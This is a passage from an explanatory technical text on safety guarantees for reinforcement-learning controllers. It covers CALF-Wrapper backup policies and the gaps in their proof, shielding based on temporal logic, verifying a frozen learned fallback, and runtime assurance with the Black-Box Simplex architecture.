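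The counting argument explains this result, because noise can't push a value above the cap and every pass still raises the record by at least the margin. A single large overestimate can raise the record so far that later states fail the test, so the backup controls more steps. The experiment didn't include consistent errors, such as those of a critic that overrates speed on every wet ramp. Theorem 1 covers these errors too, so the guarantee would still hold, though the return could be lower.

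For comparison, Malaniya and colleagues trained policies with a penalty for missing the goal. After enough training, these policies reached the goal in 99% to 100% of trials without a backup. Early versions reached it in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of trials in the four tasks, whereas CALF-Wrapper at the 10% setting reached it in every trial with the weak policies.

### What the inherited proof leaves out

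CALF-Wrapper doesn't prevent safety violations on the way to the goal. The underwater vehicle's backup, for example, goes straight through the contaminated zone. If entering the zone counted as a violation, the system could commit one on every trip and still satisfy Theorem 1.

The proof also requires a backup that already has the property, which Malaniya and colleagues assume but don't prove for their four backups. The backups' perfect records are good evidence, but by the rule of three, 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The trials also can't show that a backup succeeds from every possible state.

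### Shielding

*Shielding* instead keeps the agent from ever breaking a stated rule, even while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. Their examples include rules that a tank must always hold at least 1 litre of water and that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

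Suppose the tank must also not exceed 10 litres. The valve adds 1 litre per second, and people draw between 0 and 1 litre per second. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. If it opens at 8 litres and nobody draws water, the level is only 9 after one second but reaches 11 after three. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 7 litres. If the valve is closed at 1 litre, the shield permits only opening it.

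Before learning starts, the engineer calculates these limits by treating the task as a game against the environment. The calculation first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in unmarked states. It can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice, or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it.

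Unlike AASC's risk critic, a shield doesn't have to learn from accidents, and its guarantee holds from the first step of training, however badly the learner or its sources behave. The engineer needs only a simplified model of the task, but that model must allow for every way the real environment can behave. If people can draw 2 litres per second and the model assumes less, the tank may run low despite the shield. For the robot, the model would have to include wet ramps.

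### Freezing and verifying a learned fallback

A learned fallback can't serve as the proven backup while it is still training, because every update would require a new proof. Even if each version could reach the goal on its own, a robot that switches between versions as the fallback updates might never get there. For example, if the updates alternate between passing a pillar on the left and passing it on the right, the robot could turn back and forth in front of the pillar forever.

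An engineer could instead stop training the fallback and try to verify the frozen version. The first step is to remove the randomness used for exploration. The partly trained fallback on the wet ramp went fast with probability 0.02, which gives an 87% chance of at least one fall in 100 trips. If the frozen version always takes its most likely action, it always goes slow there.

The engineer then needs a model of the target task with limits on its errors, which the fallback didn't need for learning. The calculation starts from a set of possible states, finds all the actions the network might choose in them and all the states that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. A tool called α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's output for a whole set of inputs. Malaniya and colleagues suggest it for their critic, but it could also be used for a policy. It analyzes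 only the network, so the engineer still has to combine its results with the model of the robot.

This calculation may fail even if the fallback is safe, because the overestimates can grow until they include an unsafe state. Maderbacher and colleagues note that no method can decide in every case whether such a system can reach a given set of states, and they limit their method to linear dynamics. Avoiding unsafe states also doesn't guarantee that the fallback reaches the goal, so the engineer has to show separately that it keeps making progress.

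A successful verification covers only the frozen fallback, within the region the calculation examined. It would not apply under a softmax gate, which always leaves the source policies some weight, so the system needs a switch that can give the fallback complete control. To let the agent keep learning, an engineer could use the verified copy as the backup, train a second copy, and replace the backup only after the new one passes the same verification.

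The alternative is to check the backup's commands during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. A robot could do the same by storing the last plan that passed the check, such as a sequence of commands that brings it to a stop, and following that plan whenever a new one fails. The plans could even come from a fallback that is still training, because the proof would depend on the check and its model of the robot.
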